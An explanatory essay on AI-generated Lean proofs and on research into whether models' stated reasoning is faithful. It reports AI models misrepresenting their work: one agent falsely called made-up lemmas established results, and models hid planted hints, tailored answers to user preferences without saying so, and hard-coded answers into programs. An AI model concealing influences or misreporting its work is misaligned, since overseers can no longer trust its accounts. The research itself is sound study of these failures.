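# What a machine-checked AI proof establishes, and where the model's reasoning still matters

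## Proof checkers, AI provers and stated reasoning

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in enough detail that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic and a short list of axioms. The programs that check these proofs are called proof assistants, and they include Automath, Mizar, Isabelle, Rocq (until recently called Coq) and Lean. For decades, people wrote formal proofs by hand. AI models now do much of this writing. They translate published proofs into formal ones and also find proofs of statements that nobody had proved before.

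A proof checker examines only the proof, so its verdict is the same whether the proof came from a professor, a search program or a language model that gave a false account of how it found the argument. The false account therefore does not seem to matter for the theorem itself. Details of how proof assistants work and how models use them determine how far that holds and what people who oversee AI systems still cannot learn from a checked proof.

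Formal proofs have recently become much larger and faster to produce. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its models had generated a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Using AI to translate mathematics from ordinary language into a formal one is called autoformalisation. It is no longer limited to laboratories, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

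### A theorem in Lean

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. It is also a programming language, and a proof in it looks like a short program. The theorem below, adapted from the MIT lecture notes of Freer and Subramanian (2026), states the trivial fact that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
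  apply And.intro h.right
  exact h.left
```

The statement is everything before `:=`. It introduces two propositions, p and q, gives the name h to the assumption that both are true, and puts the conclusion after the last colon. To know what the theorem claims, a reader needs only the statement and any definitions it uses.

The proof comes after `:=`. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both. The first tactic applies that rule and uses the right-hand part of h to prove q. The second tactic proves the remaining proposition, p, with the left-hand part of h.

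Lean runs the tactics and obtains a third thing, the proof term:

```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This term goes to the kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects a finished proof. In Lean every proposition is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by working out the type of a term. Here `h.right` has type q and `h.left` has type p, so the whole term turns an assumption of type p ∧ q into an object of type q ∧ p, as the statement requires. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the result would have type p ∧ q and the kernel would reject it.

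The tactics can be as elaborate or as badly written as one likes, because a faulty tactic produces a term that fails the check. Freer and Subramanian put the size of Lean's main kernel at about 8,000 lines of code, few enough for people to inspect. Lean now also ships with four further kernels for rechecking (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A certificate is a formal statement together with a proof that a kernel can check without trusting whoever wrote it. The certificate is valid if the proof derives the statement from the accepted axioms, and a checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow from them. The generator is whatever produced the proof, whether a person, a search program or an AI model.

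Lean's logic has three standard axioms beyond its basic rules:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, so that one can replace the other anywhere.
- `Quot.sound` concerns objects that mathematicians choose to treat as the same. One can build the integers out of pairs of natural numbers, for instance, with (1, 3) and (2, 4) both standing for −2, and the axiom makes those two pairs equal in the new system.
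- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection known to have one, without revealing which. It allows proofs that something exists even though nobody can exhibit it, as most modern mathematics requires.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal, true or false, and lets the file compile, so that a person or a model can sketch a long proof and fill the gaps later. Lean records each use as a dependence on an extra axiom, `sorryAx`. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, the editor marks a theorem as proved even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on. A complete proof shows at most the three standard axioms, and `and_flip` needs none of them.

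Hardly any interesting theorem is proved from scratch in this way. Mathlib, a shared library that Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl began in 2017, holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any new proof can use. Its coverage affects what AI provers can do, since a model that needs a standard result missing from Mathlib has to prove that result first.

### The loop between model and checker

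*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, Google DeepMind, May 2026) describes a "basic agent". A person supplies a Lean file containing the definitions, the target theorem and a `sorry` where the proof should go. Markers show which parts of the file the agent may edit, and the target statement lies outside them. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then works on the file in sessions. It writes out some reasoning in ordinary prose and replaces a piece of the file. Lean then either compiles the file or returns an error message showing where it breaks, which the model uses to make its next edit.

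When the session ends, a separate tool called SafeVerify confirms that the theorem has not changed and that the file has not gained any forbidden axioms. If the file fails, the agent returns to its previous version. If the file passes but still contains a `sorry`, the model leaves a comment about the session's findings and a new session begins, with only the file carried over. The agent stops when it has a version with no `sorry` or runs out of budget. Many copies of the agent run in parallel without sharing anything, and the search ends when one succeeds.

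The paper's "full-featured" agent adds access to AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system trained to prove theorems in Lean, to which it can send small gaps. It also adds a shared pool of unfinished proofs. A checker can't rank these, because it counts a proof with one gap and a hopeless proof alike as unproved. A cheaper model therefore compares them and gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, and the agent spends more of its effort on the ones with high ratings.

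One example run concerns a question that had been open since 1996. It involves every sum of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1 and one whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The formal statement left the answer, true or false, to be filled in. After five minutes the model chose "false" and broke the proof into four lemmas (smaller results on the way to the theorem). AlphaProof proved three. The model judged the fourth too large a step and split it up, and after some more edits AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

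Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full-featured agent on all 353 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that volunteers had stated in Lean. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. Because a Gemini model had written the formal statements for the OEIS set, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's known opening terms, and people later reviewed the statements of the conjectures it proved.

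The researchers then ran the basic agent 100 times on each of the nine solved Erdős problems, and it solved all nine, so these proofs did not require the full-featured agent's extra machinery. The full-featured agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but the basic agent cost less on most of the others. Because the comparison covers only problems that the full-featured agent had already solved, it doesn't show how the basic agent would have done on all 353. The results also depended on the model, as the basic agent solved none of the nine with two smaller Gemini models.

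The price of a few hundred dollars covers the solved problems and excludes the search through the other 344. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine formal statements belong to seven Erdős problems, and that the agent unambiguously settled four of those problems. For some of the others, it proved a variant or one part of the question.

Adamczewski and Bloom's own test addresses the complaint about cost. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures in advance for their interest and difficulty. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none. The cost was about $10,000 per solved problem, including failed attempts, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open question. GPT-6 Astra's success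 rate of 3 percent is close to that of the DeepMind agent, but the two sets of problems differ too much in difficulty to compare the systems by these rates.

Simple loops have become a normal way to run such tests. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark on the same 492 conjectures, gives the model a command line, a text editor and a readout of its remaining budget, and caps spending at $50 per conjecture on the full set. Adding subagents or a library of mathematical papers did not improve accuracy.

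### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, somewhat less than half of them with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions to ask of any Lean code, above all code written by AI, before believing that it shows a theorem to be correct:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
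2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Only a reader can judge whether a formal theorem states what people intended, since a misstated theorem may compile without errors and no program has access to their intentions. The reader also has to check every definition the theorem depends on.

Compiling a short proof file is a formality, but compiling a long one can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He declined to make any claim about the proof until he could see it compile, which he managed after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

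The third question is needed because code can compile without proving the claimed result. The theorem may rest on a `sorry`, an added axiom, or a definition altered in a way that makes the statement easy. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against all of these with Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator starts from a trusted copy of the statement and compiles the submitted proof in isolation. It accepts the proof only if the theorem and every definition under it are identical to the trusted version, the only axioms are the standard three, and the whole proof passes a fresh check by the kernel. The Lean Language Reference recommends this kind of check for proofs that may be deliberately misleading, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

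A recent case prompted Buzzard's last question. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, because of a programming error. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers fixed the error within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

### Stated reasoning and three ways to go wrong

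None of Buzzard's questions is about how the model found its proof, though models write a good deal about that. In the run on sums of base-3 and base-4 numbers, the model wrote out its reasoning before each edit and summarized its plan at the end, but the kernel received none of this text.

A model's stated reasoning, also called its chain of thought, is the text in which it sets out steps towards an answer. Reasoning faithfulness is the degree to which that text reflects the process that produced the answer. A formal statement has statement fidelity if it means what people intended by the informal claim. Proof correspondence holds when a human-language proof and a formal proof make the same argument.

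Models' comments about their own proofs can be wrong. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined their agent's failed attempts and found lemmas that the agent had left as `sorry`, explaining that they were established results in the literature, when it had in fact made several of them up. The checker still counted each of these lemmas as a gap, regardless of the comment.

A file that passes every check can cause more confusion. Suppose someone asks a model whether n² + n is even for every integer n. The model answers yes and writes a short proof: n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive integers is even. It also writes a Lean proof, which the kernel accepts. Any one of the three properties may still fail while the other two hold.

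Statement fidelity fails if the claim includes negative n but the Lean theorem covers only the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The formal proof can use the same factoring argument, and the model may have described its reasoning truthfully, but nobody has checked the negative cases. The kernel accepts the proof because the narrower theorem is also true.

To illustrate proof correspondence, suppose the Lean theorem covers all integers, but its proof never factors anything. Instead, it treats even n and odd n separately, using the facts that even plus even is even and odd plus odd is even. The claim is now beyond reasonable doubt, but the written proof has not been checked, so a slip in it would have gone unnoticed. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn more generally in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument to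 get it accepted, so successful compilation does not show that the original was right.

Reasoning faithfulness can fail even when the theorem is the intended one and the Lean proof factors n² + n just as the written proof does. Suppose the question came with a note giving the answer as "yes", and the model would have agreed with whatever answer the note gave. The model took its answer from the note and worked out the factoring afterwards, but its chain of thought presents the factoring as the route to the answer and leaves out the note. The theorem is just as certain, but nobody could discover the omission from the Lean file, which would be identical if the model had reached its answer by factoring.

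## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer

In the n² + n example, a kernel had checked the proof, so the note that the model left out of its reasoning did not affect the theorem. Most answers from AI models come without a certificate. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a contract gets an answer with some reasoning, and can follow the steps to see whether they support the answer. The reasoning is also evidence about the model, because it looks like a record of what the model considered and what it was trying to do.

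A model's stated reasoning can support its answer without showing how the model reached it, even for a simple sum. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That description correctly shows that the sum is 95, but it is a poor account of what the model did because it leaves out the lookup. Conversely, a model that wrote "I said yes because you seemed to be hoping for it" might be describing itself accurately while giving no reason to believe the answer.

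If a reader can check every step of an argument, it doesn't matter how the model came up with it. Without a certificate, readers can rarely do this, because some steps rest on facts they can't look up and they leave most of a long argument unread. They then trust the answer partly because it seems to have come from careful reasoning. That trust is misplaced if the model settled on the answer first and wrote the steps to fit, since it could have written equally fluent steps for a wrong answer. Faithfulness therefore matters for judging the answer to the extent that readers can't check the steps themselves, and it always matters when the reasoning is used as evidence about the model.

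Many researchers treat a model's stated reasoning as a true account of how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that involve chain of thought, and estimate that 217 make a central claim that depends on this assumption. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

Barez and colleagues also set out criteria for a faithful explanation. Changing a step should change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the stated reasoning, not on some unstated factor. The text should include every factor critical to the result, though it need not describe every internal computation. Their last criterion, that the steps be good reasoning, differs from the others because a model can reason badly and report it accurately. Experimenters test the other criteria by changing the model's input or the reasoning itself.

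### Planting a hint

The most common test, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), works like the note in the n² + n example. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, records the model's answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to the hinted option, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The experimenter excludes cases where the model does not switch, since the hint had no visible effect.

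Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they placed solved examples before the question and reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a suite of tasks. The models' reasoning never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong options, so a reader could not have relied on a detailed argument as a sign that the answer was right.

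In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of the experiment on models trained to reason at length before they answer. They put six kinds of hint in exam questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

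In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the six-hint design on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Across 498 questions and 41,832 runs, the share of hint-driven answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little, but the 50-point range across models is too wide for the scoring method to explain.

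These figures count what a model writes while it is thinking, which users often do not see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which the same kind of model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of them, the thinking text mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither did, so someone who read only the final answers would have missed most of the hints. This matters for the most widely used models, because Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini return at most a summary of their reasoning to outside developers (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026, *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*). Most of the 2026 evidence therefore comes from open-weight models.

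An agent also encounters influences outside the question. The theorem-proving agent described earlier reads error messages and notes from previous sessions, and an office assistant reads email. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference…*, tested whether the source of a cue affects what the model writes down. They gave 15 open-weight models questions with two defensible sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed which side the user favoured. This material appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. It was either a plain summary of the preference or raw data, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer it.

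Gema and colleagues also used a stricter standard for disclosure. A model can mention a preference in passing and then write an answer that serves it, so they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. They counted only questions on which the model took no firm side without the cue. One AI judge saw only the reasoning, and another saw only the answer.

Between 43 and 58 percent of answers followed the user's preference in each of the four conditions, so the models were using the cues wherever they came from. All 15 models recorded the decision to follow the preference in their reasoning less often when the cue came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues also counted how often, across all the responses they scored,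 the answer followed the preference but the reasoning didn't record that decision. This happened more often with tool outputs in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 points. A second judge model gave higher disclosure rates throughout but reproduced the main pattern.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the conclusion researchers usually draw from hint tests. They argue that any explanation in words leaves things out, so a model that doesn't mention a hint may have given an incomplete account rather than a false one. To test this, they sampled 128 responses per question from small models and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch of 16 would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance rose to nearly 90 percent for a Gemma model but stayed below 50 percent for two Llama models. When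 the hint was hidden in metadata or in small visual marks, extra samples barely raised the chance.

They are right that omitting a factor doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false. But an overseer usually reads one response, not sixteen, and wants to know what decided the answer. Reasoning that omits the deciding factor doesn't show the overseer that, whether one calls it unfaithful or incomplete.

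### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Hint tests change the question, but Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the question fixed and changed the reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In their truncation test, they made the model answer with none of its reasoning, then with only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the answer was probably fixed before the reasoning began.

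The results varied widely by subject. On two sets of school science questions and one of elementary science facts, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time. Writing out steps also helped the model more on AQuA, raising its accuracy from 28 to 43 percent, while on the easiest science set it scored 96 percent with or without them.

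They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one AQuA question, 30 percent of a fictional people own a television, 24 percent of those owners have at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole people has at least four. The model correctly worked out 7.2 percent. The researchers then changed the 24 to 20 in one sentence of its reasoning and let the model continue. It arrived at 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent, so in this case its answer clearly depended on the written steps.

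Replacing the written reasoning with a string of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so extra computing time does not explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning left performance about the same, so the benefit does not seem to come from information hidden in the choice of words. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their stated reasoning than smaller ones. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on written steps when it can't do the task without them. If so, the reasoning is more likely to affect the answer on a hard problem than on an easy one, but which problems are easy changes with every generation of models.

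A model's answer can depend on its written steps even when those steps omit something that influenced them. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that the hint test had labelled unfaithful and replaced it with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases, and for one model and hint type in 60 percent. They also found that part of a hint's effect passes through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For instance, the professor's opinion might affect which facts the model writes down, and those facts then lead to the professor's answer. A reader may confirm each fact without noticing that the selection was one-sided.

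A correct answer also doesn't mean that the written steps support it. Barez and colleagues describe a "silent correction", in which a model gives the length of a triangle's longest side as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 in the next line without comment. The model reports the right perimeter, but a reader who followed the written steps would get a different number.

### One chain of reasoning, many possible answers

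A model chooses each token, a word or a piece of one, at random from a probability distribution. The same reasoning can therefore lead to different answers, and someone who reads the reasoning and one answer learns little about the others. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how much a fixed chain of reasoning determines the answer.

Their program, also called BEAVER, treats the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. It explores the most probable branches first and applies a fixed test to each finished answer. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers that pass and, separately, of those that fail. If the passes found so far total 0.58 and the failures 0.09, the chance of a passing answer must lie between 0.58 and 0.91, because the unexplored branches could all fail or all pass. These bounds are mathematically guaranteed for that test, model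 and maximum answer length.

To test code security, Wadhwa and colleagues had two reasoning models each write 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts. Each prompt contained C or C++ code that stopped just before a line that a benchmark labels insecure, and the model had to continue it. The instructions also pressed the model not to write safe code. The researchers kept each chain fixed and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow. They called a chain's answer risky if BEAVER could prove that the chance of insecure code was above 10 percent. They counted a chain as safe if the last piece of code drafted in it passed the same security test. They ran a parallel experiment on toxic text, where they counted a chain as safe if the model decided in it to refuse.

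| Task | Model | Chains that looked safe | Of these, answer proved risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Secure code | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 164 | 80 (49%) |
| Toxic text | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Toxic text | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |

The secure-code rates are easy to misread. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft in the reasoning passed the security test only because it stopped before the dangerous line, which the answer then included. A reader of the reasoning would have missed the risk, even though the models had not decided on safe code and then written something else. An explicit decision to refuse predicted the answer much better.

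The reasoning also influenced the answer, though it didn't always show what the answer would be. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten code prompts led to risky answers after some chains and safe answers after others, as did five of the ten for the Qwen model. The percentages are rough because each task had only ten prompts, and they come from prompts written to provoke bad behaviour.

### Computing the answer from the steps

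Some designs have a program compute the answer from the model's reasoning steps, so that the answer has to follow from them. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) proposes one. It starts with an arithmetic problem about a boy who sells Lego sets to buy video games. The model's working ends at 200 dollars, but its next sentence gives the answer as 0. This can happen in ordinary chain of thought because the model writes the answer as more text.

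In their system the model translates the question into a program with comments, and a separate interpreter runs it. For a question about a car park that holds three cars when two more arrive, the model writes something like this:

```
# How many cars are there at first?
cars_at_first = 3
# How many arrive?
cars_arriving = 2
# How many are there now?
cars_now = cars_at_first + cars_arriving
```

Python runs the code and returns 5, and the model never generates the answer itself. For other tasks, Lyu and colleagues used other solvers, including a logic language for questions such as whether an apple sinks in water and a planning program for a household robot. The method beat ordinary chain of thought on nine of ten benchmarks.

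The guarantee is that the answer results from the stated steps. Lyu and colleagues do not claim that anyone can interpret how the model produced the program. The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either, because only the code runs, and in the main experiments nothing forced the comments to agree with it. For a similar system, *Logic-LM* (2023), the guarantee depends on the model having formulated the problem correctly. If the model had mistakenly entered 4 as the initial number of cars, the answer 6 would follow from the steps just as strictly.

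The program also leaves out everything that happened before the model wrote it. Amonkar and colleagues told three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling problems, logic puzzles and planning tasks, and to leave the solving to those programs. In 85 percent of 2,000 attempts, the models did at least some of the solving in their reasoning anyway, usually reaching a complete answer before they wrote the program. Most of the programs still searched for a solution from scratch. But of the 1,791 that ran, 163 took at least part of the answer from the reasoning, and 47 printed an answer without computing it.

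In the car-park example, this would mean replacing the last line with `cars_now = 5`. Python would still get the same number by running the stated steps, but those steps would no longer be evidence for it. Checks on the output can't catch this when the number is right, and all 26 hard-coded programs with a correct answer passed. When the model's reasoning had reached a wrong answer, none of the 19 hard-coded programs was correct, compared with 32 percent of the programs that searched for the answer. Asking the models more firmly not to solve the problem reduced hard-coding by about a quarter. Hiding the problem's values until the program ran reduced it by 97 percent with no loss of accuracy, because the models no longer had the numbers they needed to solve the problem.

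A related approach checks the steps instead of running them. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies Lean's type-checking method to chain of thought. GPT-5 writes each step in a fixed form, such as `Compute-Add: 6+7=13`. A checker gives each quantity a type and a unit and rejects invalid steps, such as adding dollars to a count of objects. It then links the valid steps into a graph and looks for a path from the numbers in the question to the final answer. The system samples three attempts per question, keeps those that pass, and returns their most common answer.

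On 199 grade-school word problems, Perrier's more permissive version got 69.8 percent right, compared with 19.6 percent when GPT-5 gave only an answer. That comparison doesn't show how much the type checks helped, because the answer-only runs also lacked written working. A better measure is to compare attempts that passed the check with those that failed it. The first group was right 87.2 percent of the time and the second 40.9 percent, so checking the form of the steps does pick out better arguments.

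Perrier goes further and treats a chain that passes the check as certifying the model's computational faithfulness. The check doesn't support this, because it looks only at the written steps, and a model that found its answer some other way could write steps that pass. A chain that passes can also reach a wrong answer. The permissive version of the check accepts a chain if at least 30 percent of its steps have valid inputs and at least one path reaches the conclusion, and 75 of the 586 attempts it accepted were wrong.

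A kernel-checked proof is the limiting case of these designs. The kernel requires every step to be correct and accepts nothing that rests on a number the model simply typed in. The steps are about as strong as evidence can be for the theorem, but they are no better than the car-park program as evidence about how the model found the proof, because the proof term records a route from the axioms to the theorem and not the search that found it.

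A system can produce a machine-checked proof without stating any reasoning. In Zhou and Li's *SCOPE* (2026), a small language model of 135 million parameters picks one operation at a time from a fixed list, and a separate engine carries it out in exact arithmetic. A compiler then uses templates to turn the sequence, about six operations long on average, into a Lean proof. Lean accepted proofs for 191 of 218 problems on induction, inequalities and divisibility. The language model writes no prose, so there is no chain of thought to check for faithfulness. Researchers can still read the probability the model gave to each operation at each step, which the finished Lean file does not contain.

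## Why a checked proof stands whatever produced it

No mathematician can check every result that their own work builds on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, they tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. With a formal proof they can build on a result without knowing anything about its author. The argument for this has four steps:

1. The kernel's verdict depends only on the formal statement and the proof.
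2. The kernel is sound.
3. The formal statement means what people intended.
4. So the verdict supports the claim equally well whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

If the four steps hold, knowing whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful adds nothing to the case for the claim, because faithfulness concerns how the model found the proof.

Step 1 follows because Lean's kernel receives only the statement, the proof term, and the definitions and earlier theorems they use. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) states that a successful check establishes the encoded proposition relative to the kernel, the definitions, the imported results and the axioms. A reader can examine all of these without access to the model.

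The argument depends on steps 2 and 3, and both sometimes fail, because kernels have had bugs and formal statements have missed their intended meaning. Some researchers already work as if only these two conditions mattered. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a project in which no person reviews any proof. People ask only whether the proof checked and whether its statement is the intended one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) draws the same conclusion about proofs from unsupervised runs: "nobody needs to trust the model's reasoning, only the checker."

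### Three authors of one proof

The earlier claim that n² + n is even for every integer n has a short proof in Lean:

```
theorem sq_add_even (n : ℤ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Int.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The second line factors the expression, the third substitutes the factored form, and the last cites a Mathlib theorem that the product of two consecutive integers is even.

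Suppose identical copies of this file come from three sources. The first is a student who noticed the factoring and understands why it works. The second is a script that combines tactics and library theorems at random until something compiles. The third is the model from the earlier example, which took its answer from a note and made up a story about discovering the factoring.

If the three had only asserted the claim, a sensible person would have believed them to different degrees. The table gives made-up figures for those degrees of belief and for each author's chance of producing an accepted proof if the claim is true.

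| Author | Belief in the claim on the author's word | Chance of an accepted proof if the claim is true | Belief once the kernel accepts the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Random script | 50% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Model with an invented story | 70% | 60% | 100% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. Write C for "the claim is true", V for "the kernel accepts the proof" and G for everything about the author and how they worked:

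```
                        P(V | C, G) × P(C | G)
P(C | V, G) = -------------------------------------------------------
              P(V | C, G) × P(C | G)  +  P(V | not C, G) × P(not C | G)
```

If the kernel is sound, the statement is the intended one and the axioms are true, the kernel cannot accept a proof of a false claim, so P(V | not C, G) is zero for every author and the last term disappears. For the script, this leaves 0.001 × 0.5 divided by 0.001 × 0.5, which is 1. The student's figures are larger, but they cancel in the same way.

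In the vocabulary of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, the certificate "screens off" the generator from the claim:

P(claim | certificate, process) = P(claim | certificate)

Once someone has the certificate, further facts about how the proof was produced do not change the probability that the claim is true. A better author produces accepted proofs more often, but an accepted proof from a poor author supports its claim just as strongly. Without a certificate, facts about the process can matter. In the hint experiments, learning that a model had followed a planted hint was a good reason to doubt its answer, however convincing its argument looked.

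Screening off also explains why failed attempts don't count against a proof. A medical researcher who ran 100 trials and published only the one that succeeded would mislead readers, because one trial in 100 may succeed by chance. The DeepMind agent that worked on the Erdős problems ran many copies of itself and discarded the failures, but the proofs it kept are no weaker for it. This depends on the zero in the formula, the chance that the checker accepts a bad proof. If that chance is even slightly above zero, the number of attempts matters, and so does whether the generator was looking for the checker's weaknesses.

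Some mathematical evidence does depend on how it was produced. Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers picks a number at random and uses it in a calculation that most composite (non-prime) numbers fail. For any odd composite, at least three quarters of the possible choices make it fail, so its chance of passing with ten random choices is below one in a million. But the composite number 2047 (23 × 89) passes when the choice is 2, so someone who picked 2 on purpose could present a genuine record of it passing the test.

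Pollack (1997) argues in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that a probabilistic proof may convince a reader who tosses the coins, but a written record of someone else's tosses is not convincing, because that person may have faked them. The value of such a record depends on how its author produced it. A formal proof contains no random choices that a reader has to take on trust.

### Separating the search from the check

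Reichenbach also gave the older philosophical version of the idea in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). He distinguished the context of discovery (how someone arrives at an idea) from the context of justification (the grounds on which others should accept it). One of his examples was the difference between how a thinker finds a theorem and how the thinker presents it to the public. A justification can be good even if the idea was discovered in a strange or disreputable way.

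Reichenbach's distinction concerned how to assess ideas, and computer scientists later built it into software. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, one of the earliest proof assistants, in the late 1960s. A system meets what people now call the de Bruijn criterion if it can write out its proofs in full for a small, separate program to check. It then doesn't matter how large or unreliable the system that finds the proof is.

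LCF, which Robin Milner and colleagues developed in the 1970s, uses a programming language to separate proof search from proof checking. Theorems in LCF have their own data type, and only a few trusted functions, one for each rule of logic, can create an object of that type. One function, for example, takes a theorem p and a theorem q and returns the theorem p ∧ q. Users can write any search program, but the language lets it produce theorems only through the trusted functions.

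LCF did not have to store its proofs, so an outsider who doubted a theorem had to run the search again in the same system. De Bruijn's approach produces a proof that the outsider can check with another program, which makes a certificate possible.

Lean follows de Bruijn in this respect. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) notes that Lean's tactics, Mathlib and the elaborator (the part of Lean that turns what a person writes into a full proof term) total millions of lines of code, any of which could contain a bug that produces an incorrect proof. The system it describes therefore treats all of this code as untrusted, along with the machine-learning component, and relies on the kernel to catch errors. An AI prover is another untrusted component in this design.

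Pollack's paper makes the fullest case for relying on the check alone. Pollack considers how a person could come to believe Fermat's Last Theorem from a formal proof too long to read. A machine can settle the formal question of whether the file contains a derivation. Whether the derived formula is Fermat's Last Theorem is an informal question, so a person has to read the statement, the assumptions and the definitions they use. The reader doesn't need to understand the tactics that built the proof or the intermediate lemmas.

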